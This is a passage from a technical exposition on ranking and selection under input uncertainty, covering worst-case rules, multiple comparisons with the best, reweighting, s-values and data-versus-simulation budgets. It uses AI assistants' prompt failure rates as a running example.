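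The bound is of little use for planning a test, because it is very loose and the tester would need to know the true means. If the line is at 6.5 per cent and the company treats its results as normally distributed, it would need about 1.7 million runs to bring the bound down to 5 per cent, more than three times as many as the two-stage procedure requires. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be conservative. Its value is in showing that the procedure is reliable despite being greedy. They also assume normally distributed results. They say that much of the argument extends to other distributions, but starting with a single pass-or-fail run per scenario would work poorly for the company, because many scenarios would tie.

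### A loser's worst case can stay unknown

As the budget grows, additive allocation concentrates on exactly k + m − 1 scenarios, and all the others get only a limited number of runs. Li and colleagues proved that these k + m − 1 scenarios need not include each rival's true worst case, although Gao and colleagues' calculation suggests that they should. Any distribution that makes a rival worse than the best system's worst case has some chance of being the only one under which the tester keeps running that rival.

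This can happen with A, which fails on 9 per cent of prompts under P2 and 12 per cent under P3. Suppose A passes its first few tests under P3 by luck. P2 then looks worse, so the company runs A under P2 in every round. A's average failure rate settles at about 9 per cent, well above D's 6 per cent, so A never becomes the leader. The company is right to reject A, even though it may never test A under P3 again. But B is worse than D's worst case only under P3, and C only under P1, so the company has to find those mixes to rule out B and C.

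Saving these runs has a drawback if the company also wants to report how each assistant performed. From its records, it would estimate A's worst-case failure rate at about 9 per cent, when the true figure is 12. A procedure that is reliable for choosing D can therefore understate how badly a rejected assistant might behave. Anyone who needs an accurate figure for A, perhaps because another team already uses it, needs extra runs. Wan and colleagues' procedure would eventually provide that figure because every scenario keeps getting runs, as they showed in proving the procedure consistent.

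### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested additive allocation on 10 systems and 5 distributions, or 50 scenarios. The probability of a wrong selection fell roughly exponentially both with their procedure and with an equal division of runs, but much faster with theirs. In two trials with a budget of a million runs each, nearly all the runs went to 14 scenarios, the k + m − 1 that the theory predicts. The fifth system's true worst distribution was the first, but most of that system's runs went to the third distribution in one trial and the second in the other. The tester still picked the best system in both trials.

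Gao and colleagues' rule behaved similarly, although they designed it to concentrate on the true worst cases. With about 7.5 million runs, the tester again concentrated on 14 scenarios, which usually did not include the rivals' true worst cases. A more recent rule from Wan, Li and Hong showed the same pattern.

Running each scenario once per round is simple but wasteful, because some rivals are much harder to rule out than others. Li and colleagues let the tester divide the runs in the second and third steps using any established rule from ordinary selection. Top-two Thompson sampling, a Bayesian rule that concentrates on the apparent best option and its closest challenger, gave the best results in nearly all settings. On the artificial problems, every version that used an established rule did better than plain additive allocation, equal division and Wan and colleagues' procedure. Gao and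 colleagues' rule, which Li and colleagues regard as one of these versions, also did better than Wan and colleagues' procedure, whereas Wan and colleagues had found the reverse with large budgets. The two studies used different arrangements of means and different numbers of initial runs, so neither settles which procedure is better in general.

The results were similar in two more realistic examples. One had 36 restocking policies and 4 possible demand distributions. The other was a smaller version of the queue whose customers give up, with 4 staffing levels and only 20 observed service times. Top-two Thompson sampling did best in both. In the queue, Gao and colleagues' rule sometimes did worse than Wan and colleagues' procedure.

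Li and colleagues also examined using the same random inputs for several scenarios, a common way to make comparisons more precise. Sharing inputs among systems under the same distribution helped, because all the systems then face the same easy or hard cases and luck affects them equally. But sharing inputs among distributions for the same system made wrong selections more likely, because a weak system that draws easy cases then looks good under every distribution at once. With separate inputs, it would probably do badly under at least one distribution. The company should therefore give all four assistants the same prompts from P1 but be careful about reusing one set of prompts for several mixes.

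The best results came from using one run at a time in each step and updating the averages after every round. This is awkward for a company that sends thousands of prompts to a model at once and grades the answers later. Testers who want fewer rounds can use larger batches, and Li and colleagues recommend keeping the batches in the second and third steps similar in size. They leave a version for parallel computing to future work, and they don't settle how to make the probability of error fall as fast as possible. That may not be achievable in general, since Goldberger proved in 2026 that even in ordinary selection, with three or more systems, no procedure can match the ideal rate in every case.

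## When several systems could still be the best

Every rule so far picks a single system, even when the evidence is too weak to show which one is best. A tester can instead report every system that is best under at least one plausible distribution. If the plausible averages for daily demand in Song and Nelson's shop run from 24 to 28 units, the tester would report every restocking policy except the fourth. The worst-case rule would pick the third policy, although the second is cheapest at the true average.

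For the company with three usage mixes, the set of assistants that could be best depends on whether blends of those mixes count. Only A and C are best under a listed mix. But the company may well attract all three kinds of user at once, and the true distribution would then be a blend. B has the lowest failure rate when P1 and P2 contribute half each, and D does when the weights are 0.25, 0 and 0.75, so all four assistants could be best once blends count. If the company gave every possible blend equal weight, B would be best in 53 per cent of them, C in 35, A in 10 and D in 2. Considering only a short list of distributions can therefore exclude the system that is best most often. The worst-case rule avoids this problem because blending does not change any system's worst-case mean.

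### Multiple comparisons with the best

When the means are known only through test runs, the tester needs a statistical version of this set. Multiple comparisons with the best is a method that gives each system a confidence interval for its lead over its strongest rival. A negative lead means that the system trails. Song and Nelson use a version that Chang and Hsu published in 1992, which works as follows:

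1. For each pair of systems i and l, find an upper limit U_il on how far i could be ahead of l.
2. Keep system i only if U_il is above zero for every rival l.
3. For each system that stays, report the smallest of its upper limits as the most by which it could be the best.
4. For every system, use the rivals' upper limits to report how far it could be behind.

Suppose the company runs its four assistants on the mixed test set, and the observed failure rates equal the true averages. Suppose also that it can be 95 per cent confident that every observed difference is accurate to within 1 point. Each upper limit is then the observed lead plus 1 point.

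| System | Failure rate | Lead over strongest rival, in points | Could be best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.10 | −0.10 to 1.90 | Yes |
| D | 6.00 | −1.90 to 0.10 | Yes |
| C | 6.65 | −2.55 to 0 | No |
| A | 6.95 | −2.85 to 0 | No |

The subset selection rules that Corlu and Biller tested would give the company only a list of names. The intervals also show how large the differences between systems could be. If D is the best, it is the best by at most 0.1 points, so the company risks very little by choosing B. The company could also use the intervals to weigh a second criterion, such as price. If D were much cheaper, it could compare the savings with a possible loss of up to 1.9 points.

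These intervals allow for sampling error under a known distribution. If the tester has estimated the distribution, every upper limit has to be higher, and it is hard to work out by how much.

### Errors that the systems share

All the systems in a comparison usually face the same estimated distribution, so one error in the estimate affects all of them. Song (2016), in *Input-output uncertainty comparisons for optimization via simulation*, calls this the common-input-data effect.

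Suppose two assistants both do worse on coding prompts. If the share of coding prompts went from none to all, one assistant's failure rate would rise by 40 points and the other's by 30. The company estimates the share at 50 per cent from 100 logged prompts, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. This error alone puts a standard deviation of 2 points on the first assistant's failure rate and 1.5 points on the second's. If the two errors were independent, the difference between the assistants would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. But both rates depend on the same estimate, and most of the error cancels:

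(40 − 30) × 0.05 = 0.5 points

Sharing can also make a comparison worse. If the second assistant's failure rate fell by 30 points instead of rising, the errors would add up and the standard deviation would be 3.5 points. Testers face a similar risk when they give several systems the same random inputs, but they can switch to separate inputs if sharing hurts. Song and Nelson point out that this isn't an option here, because the systems will all face the same world.

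Their procedure, input–output uncertainty comparisons, uses the cancellation. It assumes the tester knows the distribution's family and must estimate only its parameters. The tester first runs every system many times under the estimated parameters. The tester then draws other parameter values that are plausible given the data, runs every system once under each, and fits a linear relationship between the parameters and each system's results. The differences between the fitted slopes show how far an error in the estimate could move each pair of systems apart. The upper limit for each pair is the observed lead plus one margin for that error and another for sampling error.

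Song and Nelson offer a plug-in version, which treats the fitted slopes as exact, and an all-in version, which also allows for error in the slopes. They tested both on 23 restocking policies, with 100 observations each of demand, delivery time and the share of an order that arrives. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with a target of 90 per cent. For comparison, they ran the usual procedure, which treats the estimated parameters as the true ones.

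| Procedure | Best policy kept | Average number of policies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring input uncertainty | 58.1% | 1.03 |
| Plug-in | 100% | 1.82 |
| All-in | 100% | 7.30 |

The usual procedure nearly always selected a single policy, and more than 40 per cent of the time it was the wrong one. The mistake mattered little here, because the best two policies cost 56.28 and 56.48 per period. But a tester who relied on the procedure would have had no sign that its 90 per cent guarantee had failed. The all-in version was far too cautious. The plug-in version kept only the best two policies, which is about as much as the data could support, but all 23 of its intervals were correct at once in only 87.4 per cent of the repetitions.

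The widths of the intervals show how to interpret a large set. If the intervals are narrow, the systems perform about equally well and any of them will do. Song and Nelson suggest that the tester could then apply a worst-case rule to the remaining systems. If the intervals are wide, the systems may differ a great deal but the data are insufficient to distinguish them, so Song and Nelson advise postponing the decision until more data arrive, if possible.

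They advise applying the worst-case rule only when the intervals are narrow, and this condition matters. If the company first kept only A and C, the assistants that are best under a listed mix, and then picked the one with the better worst case, it would choose C. It would already have discarded D, which has the best worst case of all four.

### Reweighting the data

Song and Nelson's procedure requires choosing a family of distributions, and that choice may be wrong. Gonzalez-Hodar and colleagues avoid the choice by treating the observed data as a list of weighted cases and asking which systems could be the best if the weights were somewhat different.

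With n observations, each starts with a weight of 1/n. The tester may change the weights to w_1, …, w_n as long as they add up to one and satisfy

−2 × [ln(n w_1) + … + ln(n w_n)] ≤ c

The left side is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. This measure comes from empirical likelihood, which compares how probable the observed data are under different sets of weights. The limit c is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 95 per cent target, c is 3.84 with two systems and 7.81 with four.

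The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every system many times, drawing the inputs from the observed data with equal weights.
2. Estimate how much each observation influences each system's mean. If a system tends to do better in runs that happen to use an observation more often, giving that observation more weight would raise the system's mean.
3. For each ordered pair of systems i and l, find the allowed weights that put i as far ahead of l as possible. The influences make this a problem that standard software solves quickly.
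4. Run both systems under those weights. The average difference between them is the upper limit U_il.
5. Keep every system whose upper limits are all above zero.

With k systems, the first step takes kR₁ runs and the fourth takes 2k(k − 1)R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of runs each time a system is evaluated in those steps. For nine systems, the total is 9R₁ + 144R₂ runs.

Gonzalez-Hodar and colleagues proved that, as the data accumulate, the set contains the true best system with at least the target probability if R₁ and R₂ grow faster than the number of observations. The proof requires some allowed set of weights to reproduce the true differences between the systems' means, but the reweighted data need not match the true distribution in every detail.

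They compared the method with both of Song and Nelson's versions on a queue in which customers pass through three stations. The manager chooses among nine ways of adding servers to minimize the average waiting time. The parametric versions always assumed that service times follow an exponential distribution, which was correct in half of the tests. In the other half, the true distribution had two peaks. All methods had the same number of runs and a 90 per cent target. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 repetitions in which each method kept the best system, with the average size of the set in brackets.

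| True service times | Observations per station | All-in | Plug-in | Nonparametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 99.2 (4.9) | 90.3 (2.7) | 99.7 (2.0) |
| Exponential | 400 | 99.6 (2.3) | 95.9 (1.7) | 100 (1.9) |
| Two peaks | 100 | 98.5 (5.1) | 62.7 (2.9) | 99.3 (2.2) |
| Two peaks | 400 | 97.0 (2.4) | 44.6 (1.7) | 99.4 (2.0) |

When the assumed family was wrong, extra data made the plug-in version worse, because its intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The all-in version's caution protected it only while the sample was small. All nine of its intervals were correct in 93.9 per cent of the repetitions with 100 observations, 84.4 per cent with 400 and 46.4 per cent with 1,600.

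The nonparametric method gave smaller sets than the all-in version even when the exponential assumption was right, which is more surprising. The systems it discarded may explain this. In both halves of the experiment, it only ever kept three of the nine systems, and each of the other six has a rival with at least as many servers at every station and more at one of them. For example, adding one server at each of the first two stations gives the third-shortest wait when service times are exponential, but adding two at the first and one at the second is presumably better whatever the service times are. The nonparametric method never kept the smaller option, while the all-in version, which works from fitted straight lines, kept it 86 per cent of the time with 100 observations.

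Finding the worst weights for each pair also seems to work better than adding up separate margins. Gonzalez, Milz and Song, in *Nonparametric Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons*, tried both on a similar queue with 100 observations per station. With about 1,000 runs per system, adding separate margins left an average of 6.7 of the nine systems as possible bests, and finding the worst weights left 2.2. Both methods kept the best system at least 98 per cent of the time. With 259 runs per system, finding the worst weights kept the best system 92 per cent of the time.

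The method becomes more cautious as the number of systems grows, because the limit c grows too. Gonzalez-Hodar and colleagues therefore propose a variant with a tighter limit that accounts for correlations among the differences between systems. In a test with ten systems, 100 observations per source and a 90 per cent target, they varied the number of runs used to estimate the influences.

| Runs per system for influences | Original method | Variant |
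|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.3% (5.7 systems) | 83.0% (3.0 systems) |
| 400 | 99.9% (7.3 systems) | 92.4% (3.8 systems) |

The sets grew when the tester did more runs, whereas they usually shrink. With few runs, the tester estimates the influences badly and finds weights that are not the most favourable ones. This makes the upper limits too low and the set too small. A tester who uses the variant with few runs may therefore get a short list that is wrong too often.

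### How small a shift reverses a ranking

Suppose the company has another pair of assistants, again called A and B, and gives both the same 1,000 prompts. A alone succeeds on 80 and B alone on 50. On the other 870, both succeed or both fail. A therefore leads by 30 prompts, or 3 percentage points. If the assistants were equally good, the standard deviation of this lead would be about √(80 + 50) = 11.4 prompts. The lead is about 2.6 standard deviations from zero, so it is statistically significant.

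Reweighting is simple here because a success rate is an average over single prompts. A prompt's influence on an assistant's success rate is the assistant's result on that prompt minus the assistant's average, so the company needs no further runs. To erase A's lead, the company would have to lower the total weight of the 80 prompts to 6.5 per cent and raise that of the 50 to 6.5 per cent. The left side of the empirical-likelihood formula would then be 6.99, which is above the limit of 3.84. These weights are therefore not allowed, and the company drops B and keeps only A.

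Yet the change that would erase the lead is tiny. Only 1.5 per cent of the probability has to move, from prompts on which A alone succeeds to prompts on which B alone does. Statisticians call this amount the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |q_j − p_j|

Here p_j and q_j are the probabilities of case j under P and Q. Moving one prompt's worth of weight from prompts A wins to prompts B wins reduces A's lead by two prompts, so the smallest shift that erases a lead is half the size of the lead.

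The Kullback–Leibler distance measures the shift differently:

KL(Q, P) = Σ q_j ln(q_j / p_j)

The Kullback–Leibler distance is zero when the distributions are the same and grows faster when a shift is concentrated on a few cases. It is infinite if Q includes a case that P rules out. The smallest value that erases A's lead is about 0.0035. If A alone had succeeded on 400 prompts and B alone on 370, the lead and the total variation distance would be the same as before, but the Kullback–Leibler distance would be only 0.0006. The assistants would then disagree on so many prompts that a very slight change to each one's weight would erase the lead.

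For small shifts, the left side of the empirical-likelihood formula is close to 2n times the Kullback–Leibler distance. With two systems and a 95 per cent target, the formula therefore allows distances of up to about 3.84/(2n). The next table varies the number of prompts but keeps the proportions of the example.

| Prompts | Lead in standard deviations | Largest shift allowed (KL) | Shift that erases the lead (KL) | Systems kept |
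|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.2 | 0.0096 | 0.0035 | A and B |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.0019 | 0.0035 | A |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 0.0002 | 0.0035 | A |

The allowed shift shrinks because it accounts only for chance in which prompts the company drew from a fixed distribution. The shift needed to erase the lead stays the same. With 10,000 prompts, A's lead looks overwhelming, but it would still disappear if 1.5 per cent of the probability moved in B's favour.

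A company that worries about future users needs a limit that does not shrink as the test grows, and it has to set that limit by judgement. Suppose it decides that up to 5 per cent of the probability could move in any direction. A's lead could then be anything from −7 to 13 points, so both assistants stay in the set however many prompts the company tests. To rule out B, A would need a lead of more than 10 points. The company might base its limit on how much the mix of prompts has changed from one quarter to the next, although the next change may be larger.

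It may also want to allow for both kinds of error at once. With 1,000 prompts, the empirical-likelihood limit allows A's lead to be as small as about 0.8 points. If that is the true lead, moving 0.4 per cent of the probability would erase it.

### Which shifts are plausible

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, turn the smallest reversing shift into a score between 0 and 1. The score is e^(−KL), where KL is the smallest Kullback–Leibler distance that brings a result to zero. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, and a value of 0 means that no reweighting of the data can do it. If Z is A's score minus B's on a single prompt, the formula for the average lead is

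s = min over λ of E[e^(λZ)]

In the example, Z is 1 for 8 per cent of the prompts, −1 for 5 per cent and 0 for the rest. The smallest value of 0.87 + 0.08e^λ + 0.05e^(−λ) is 0.9965, which corresponds to the distance of 0.0035.

Statistical significance does not reveal this kind of fragility. Gupta and Rothenhäusler show this with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets from 1973 that look very different when plotted but give the same fitted slope and the same p-value of about 0.002. The s-values of the slope are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0. No reweighting can remove the slope in two of the data sets, but a moderate reweighting can remove it in another.

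They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but note that any threshold should depend on the expected shifts. The 0.6 threshold is of little use for comparing AI systems graded as pass or fail, because the s-value of a lead is never less than 1 minus the lead, so any lead under 40 percentage points would trigger the warning. The score is more useful for comparing the stability of several results, which is its main intended purpose.

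A more basic objection is that the most damaging shift may be very unlikely. It is a shift toward exactly those prompts on which B beats A, and users have no reason to change their habits in that way. Gupta and Rothenhäusler therefore also consider shifts in a single characteristic, with everything else held fixed. For AI assistants, this could be the topic of the prompt.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 prompts concern code. A alone succeeds on 60 of these and B alone on 15, so A leads by 11.25 points on code. On the other 600 prompts, A alone succeeds on 20 and B alone on 35, so B leads by 2.5 points. If only the mix of topics can change, A stays ahead until the share of coding prompts falls from 40 per cent to about 18. Erasing A's lead therefore requires moving 22 per cent of the probability instead of 1.5 per cent, and the s-value is 0.90 instead of 0.9965. If A led on every topic, no change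 in the mix of topics could put B ahead, and the s-value would be 0.

This reassurance depends on the results within each topic staying the same. If users start asking harder coding questions, A's lead on code may shrink even if the share of coding prompts does not change. Dividing the prompts by difficulty as well would account for this, but each group would then contain fewer prompts and give a less reliable estimate. Reweighting also cannot account for kinds of prompts that are missing from the test set, such as long conversations.

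Real results can reverse in this way. Gupta and Rothenhäusler examined an American employment programme of the 1970s that randomly assigned 722 people to receive help or not. On average, the programme raised later earnings by an estimated $820. Changing only the participants' distribution of age, education or previous earnings could have turned the estimate negative. Other researchers had earlier singled out 445 participants, whose characteristics differed noticeably from those of the rest. The estimated effect was a gain of $1,637 in this group and a loss of $848 among the remaining participants. The loss could be due to chance, since its standard error is $657, but the gap between the two groups is about 2.6 standard errors.

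A city that wanted to copy the programme would therefore need to know who its own job seekers are. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend collecting data first on the characteristics the result is most sensitive to, and the average of each may be enough. When they reweighted one group of participants to match the other group's average age, education and previous earnings, the estimated effect came closer to the effect measured in the other group.

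## Whether to gather deployment data or run more tests

Gupta and Rothenhäusler's advice covers which data to collect first but not how much to collect. In He and Song's classification of selection problems, the tester has a fixed set of data, receives new data over time, or can choose to collect more. The rules described so far take the data as fixed. A tester who can buy more data has to decide how to split the budget between data and test runs.

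### A square-root rule

Take the two assistants whose ranking depends on the share of coding prompts, with A leading by 11p − 5 points. If the company tests both assistants on n prompts and estimates p from ℓ logged prompts, the variance of the estimated lead is

a/n + b/ℓ

Here a is 10² + 10² = 200, because each assistant's score on a prompt has a standard deviation of 10 points, and b is 11² × 0.25 = 30.25. Suppose that running and grading one test prompt on both assistants costs c₁ = $1, and that a logged prompt costs c₂ = $4 because the company has to get the user's consent and remove personal details.

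An extra dollar spent on tests reduces the variance by about a/(c₁n²), and an extra dollar spent on logs reduces it by about b/(c₂ℓ²). As long as one of these is larger, the company gains by moving money towards it. The best split makes them equal, which gives

n/ℓ = √(a c₂ / (b c₁))

For the company, this ratio is √(200 × 4 / 30.25), or about 5.1 test prompts per logged prompt. The table shows what the company can achieve with $10,000.

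| Spent on logs | Logged prompts | Test prompts | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25 | 9,900 | 67% |
| $1,000 | 250 | 9,000 | 91% |
| $4,375 | 1,094 | 5,625 | 98% |
| $9,000 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 86% |

Dividing the money equally, rather than using the best split, lowers the chance of choosing A by only about 0.1 percentage points, so rough guesses at a and b are good enough.

The square root also means that the company should spend a larger share of its budget on logs when they cost more, even though it should buy fewer of them. If a logged prompt cost $400 instead of $4, the company should buy far fewer, with about 51 test prompts for each, but spend 89 per cent of its budget on logs, up from 44 per cent.

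A company that has already started testing can directly compare how much the next dollar would reduce the variance if spent on logs or on tests. With 100 logs and 10,000 test prompts, spending it on logs reduces the variance nearly 400 times as much as spending it on tests. With 100 of each, spending it on tests reduces the variance about 26 times as much.

### Data that cannot change the choice

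The square-root rule minimises the variance of the estimated lead, but the company wants to choose the better model. Suppose A scored 12 points higher than B on coding prompts and 1 point higher on all others. Its lead would be 11p + 1, so a and b would be the same as before and the rule would give the same split. But A would be better at every value of p, so the company would need only enough tests to confirm that A leads on both kinds of prompt, and any money spent on logs would be wasted.

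Wu and Zhou give an even simpler case, in which changing the unknown parameter shifts every system's mean by the same amount, so any value of the parameter produces the right ranking. Here b is zero, so the square-root rule also allocates nothing to deployment data.

Data about the distribution are therefore worth buying only if some plausible result would change the choice. Even then, the expected improvement has to exceed the cost. The company with four assistants and three usage mixes can calculate a ceiling. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it picks B and expects a failure rate of 5.10 per cent. If it knew the true mix, it would pick A under P1 and C under P2 or P3, for an expected rate of

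0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.45 per cent

Knowing the mix is worth the difference, 1.65 points. If the company expects a million prompts and each failure costs it $1, it should pay no more than $16,500 for data about the mix, however good.

Very little data can provide most of that value. In the earlier pilot of 20 prompts, the company expected 20, 40 or 60 per cent to be coding prompts, depending on the mix. It would pick A after finding five or fewer coding prompts, B after six or seven, and C after eight or more. Averaged over all possible results, its expected failure rate falls to 4.02 per cent. The first 20 prompts therefore provide about two-thirds of the value of knowing the mix, and further data can lower the expected failure rate by at most another 0.57 percentage points. This calculation assumes that one of the three mixes is exactly right.

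The value of data also depends on the decision rule. A company that chooses by the worst case picks D and gains only from data that could remove a mix from its list. Ruling out P1 would change its choice to C, and ruling out P3 would change it to B. Ruling out P2 would not change its choice, so data that could rule out only P2 have no value to it.

### Splitting a budget among many systems

With more than two systems, each rival's gap from the best system may depend on the unknown parameter to a different degree. Wu and Zhou derive an approximate rule for this case. If b is the best system, the tester should collect

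ℓ = √( (c₁/c₂) × Σ n_i² (s_b − s_i)² v / σ_i² )

observations, where the sum covers all the rivals and c₁ is now the cost of one run of one system. As before, s_i is the rate at which a system's mean changes with the parameter, v is the variance that a single observation contributes, and n_i and σ_i are the number of runs and their standard deviation. For the two assistants, with each run costing $0.50, the formula gives the same ratio of 5.1.

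Wu and Zhou divide the runs using an established rule from ordinary ranking and selection. Each system other than the best gets runs in proportion to its variance σ_i² divided by the square of its gap from the best, so noisy systems close to the best get the most.

The tester doesn't know the gaps or sensitivities, so the procedure starts with a small sample of data and some trial runs to estimate them. The tester then calculates ℓ, collects the remaining data and uses the rest of the budget for runs under the final estimate. Wu and Zhou treat the amount of data as the key decision because no division of the runs can make up for an estimate that falls in the perturbation region. They leave the rest to existing methods.

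In 2017, Wu and Zhou tested their procedure on ten systems and compared it with spending a fixed share of the budget on data. When an observation took ten times as much of the budget as a run, their procedure did better than fixed shares of 20, 60 and 80 per cent but slightly worse than 40 per cent. When an observation took twice as much as a run, it did better than every fixed share they tried.

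They later applied it to the factory that chooses among 20 stock levels, with the same two price ratios and budgets equal to the cost of 2,000 to 6,000 runs. The share of the budget calculated from the true gaps and sensitivities came close to the best of nine fixed shares. Using estimates instead lowered the probability of correct selection at small budgets, but the difference soon shrank as the budget grew. In a second version, average demand differed by quarter, and the tester had to estimate each quarter's average separately. When data on the last two quarters became cheaper relative to data on the first two, the rule shifted purchases towards the last two.

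### Which source to sample

The version with four quarters raises the question of how to divide a data budget among several unknowns. If source q contributes b_q/ℓ_q to the variance of the lead and each observation costs c_q, the argument behind the square-root rule gives

ℓ_q in proportion to √(b_q / c_q)

Suppose A's lead also depends on the share of users who write in a language other than English, which the company can learn only from a survey. If the lead changed by 2.2 points as this share went from 0% to 100%, and the actual share were about half, b for the survey would be 1.21. If a logged prompt and a survey response cost the same, the company should buy five logged prompts for each survey response, because √(30.25/1.21) = 5.

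Kim and Song (2022), in *Optimizing Input Data Acquisition for Ranking and Selection*, address this problem using the most probable best. They consider several independent data sources, each with its own cost, and show that the most probable best is a strongly consistent estimate, meaning it settles on the true best system as data accumulate. Its main weakness, that it ignores the size of a loss, therefore matters less as the data improve. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) addresses the same problem.

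### Old runs and new data

Data often arrive gradually, as when a shop records its sales every week. A tester can use each new batch to update the estimated distribution, then rerun every system under the new estimate. It is hard to decide what to do with the earlier runs, which used less accurate estimates.

Suppose the deployment data arrive in two equal batches. The first estimate uses only the first batch, and the second uses both equally. If the tester makes the same number of runs in each stage and averages all the results, the first batch gets three-quarters of the weight and the second a quarter. This makes the input-uncertainty part of the variance 25 per cent higher than if all the runs used the final estimate. Wu and Zhou proved that this increase approaches 100 per cent as the number of stages grows.

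Their remedy is to discard a fixed share η of the runs, starting with the oldest. This reduces the influence of early estimates but leaves fewer runs to average, so the sampling part of the variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − η). The input part is multiplied by

2/(1 − η) + 2η ln η / (1 − η)²

| Share of runs discarded | Input part multiplied by | Sampling part multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
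| 20% | 1.49 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.23 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.07 | 5 |

The best share depends on which part is larger. Suppose the company with the coding prompts collects 100 logs over many stages and makes 10,000 runs per assistant along the way. If it averages all the runs, it chooses A about 74 per cent of the time. If it discards the older half of the runs, it chooses A 78 per cent of the time, close to the 81 per cent it would achieve by making all the runs after the last log arrived.

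The company could also avoid the problem without discarding anything by keeping separate averages for coding prompts and other prompts, and weighting them by the latest estimate of the share of coding prompts. A result on a coding prompt does not go out of date when that estimate changes. As with the mixed test set, this works only because the company's measure is an average over single prompts.

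*Data-Driven Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Under Input Uncertainty* (Wang and Zhou, 2022) gives a procedure based on a similar idea. It assumes a finite list of possible test cases, and the tester runs each system on cases chosen from the list. The list becomes unmanageable when test cases vary in several continuous quantities, because the tester must divide each quantity into a grid and consider every combination. A company that sorts its prompts into a few topics doesn't have this problem.

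### Eliminating systems as data arrive

In the fixed-confidence setting, the tester continues until only one system is left. Wu and Zhou adapt the elimination procedure that missed its target on the factory problem. They add a second margin to each system's confidence limits, which already have a margin for sampling error, to account for error in the estimated distribution. This second margin is wider when the data are more variable and when the system's mean is more sensitive to the parameter.

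Both margins shrink roughly in proportion to √(ln t / t), where t is the number of stages. Wu and Zhou set them so that, with the target probability, every limit is correct at every stage. When every limit is correct, the tester never drops the best system and eventually drops all the others as the margins shrink. The proof requires the tester to discard some old runs, because Wu and Zhou cannot otherwise bound the error that accumulates from the early estimates.

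They also give two faster versions. The pairwise version bounds the difference between two systems, so errors common to both cancel. The approximate version does the same with narrower margins based on a normal approximation, but has no formal guarantee. The table shows the average number of stages each version needed for the factory with one unknown demand average.

| Observations and runs per stage | Original | Pairwise | Approximate |
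|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 10,000 | 3,451 | 593 |
| 1,000 | over 5,000 | 302 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 606 | 19 | 3 |

All three versions chose the best level almost every time, so they were more cautious than necessary. Each observation is one month's demand, and even the approximate version with 100 observations per stage needed about 59,000 of them, or nearly 5,000 years of records. The experiment is useful for comparing the versions, but no factory could collect enough data to finish any of them. A tester with so little data would do better to stop early and report every level that could still be the best.

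Wu and colleagues extended the approach to batches of varying size and made it less cautious by using multiple comparisons with the best. They compared an exact and an approximate version with a standard procedure that ignores input uncertainty, using 11 systems and a target of 90 per cent. The next table shows how often each selected the best system, with the average number of stages in brackets.

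| New observations per stage | Standard | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% (24) | 99% (170) | 87% (25) |
| 10 | 83% (21) | 99% (111) | 88% (18) |
| 15 | 86% (18) | 97% (89) | 89% (16) |

The standard procedure did worst when data were scarcest. Its errors came mainly from repetitions that ended early, when the estimate was still poor. Wu and colleagues point out that a tester using a standard procedure cannot tell when it is safe to stop collecting data.

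The evidence that it misses its target is weaker than it appears in the table. The indifference zone in these tests was 0.2, but the best system's true lead was only 0.16, so the usual guarantee did not apply. With an indifference zone of 0.1, the standard procedure was right 85 per cent of the time and the approximate version 90 per cent. Each figure comes from only 100 repetitions, and the margin of error for the standard procedure is about 6 percentage points.

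The wait also grows with the number of unknown distributions. In an inventory problem, increasing the number of unknown demand distributions from two to four roughly tripled the number of stages for the exact version and less than doubled it for the approximate version.

### Collecting and testing at the same time

A single budget for gathering data and running tests does not suit many organisations, because the two use different resources. Specialists who run a customer survey cannot do a computer's work, and leaving a computer idle during the survey frees up little that the survey could use. Wang and Zhou therefore give each kind of data its own budget and let testing continue while the data come in.

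At each stage, the tester first decides how to divide the data budgets among the unknown distributions. Wang and Zhou aim to maximize the probability of acceptable estimation, which is the chance that the true best system is still the best under the estimated distribution. In practice, the tester spends the budgets on the data that help most with the comparison most at risk of being wrong. The tester then decides how to divide the runs, given the data they expect to have. The tester keeps all the old runs, so the calculation counts the input part of the variance twice.

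Wang and Zhou tested this procedure on 21 systems with six unknown distributions. Data on three of them arrived without using any of the budget, and the tester had to collect data on the other three. After 400 stages, the procedure picked the best system about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for an adapted version of Wu and Zhou's procedure, which collects all the data before testing, and 70 per cent for an equal division of both budgets.

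The advantage over collecting first is sometimes smaller. In an inventory problem with four sales channels, the figure after 1,000 stages was about 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for collecting first and 55 per cent for equal division. The more dependable benefit is that the tester has a reasonable choice at any time, whereas someone who collects all the data first has almost no basis for choosing if the decision has to be made early.

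### When the distribution will not stay still

All these procedures assume that every observation comes from the same distribution, so old data are as useful as new data. That assumption is often false for data on how people use a product. The longer a company collects data, the more likely it is that the oldest data no longer describe its current users.

Suppose the share of coding prompts has risen steadily by half a percentage point a week and now stands at 50 per cent. The company logs 100 prompts a week and can run as many tests as it likes. It must decide how many weeks of logs to use.

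| Weeks of logs | Logged prompts | Average coding share over those weeks | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 82% |
| 6 | 600 | 48.75% | 95% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 47.25% | 89% |
| 52 | 5,200 | 37.25% | almost 0% |

Six weeks of logs give the best chance of choosing A, and a full year of logs almost certainly leads to the wrong choice. Wu and Zhou's method of discarding old runs does not help, because the tester still estimates the distribution from all the data. When the distribution drifts, the company has to discard old data as well. It also has to estimate how fast the share is changing, which is harder than estimating the share itself.

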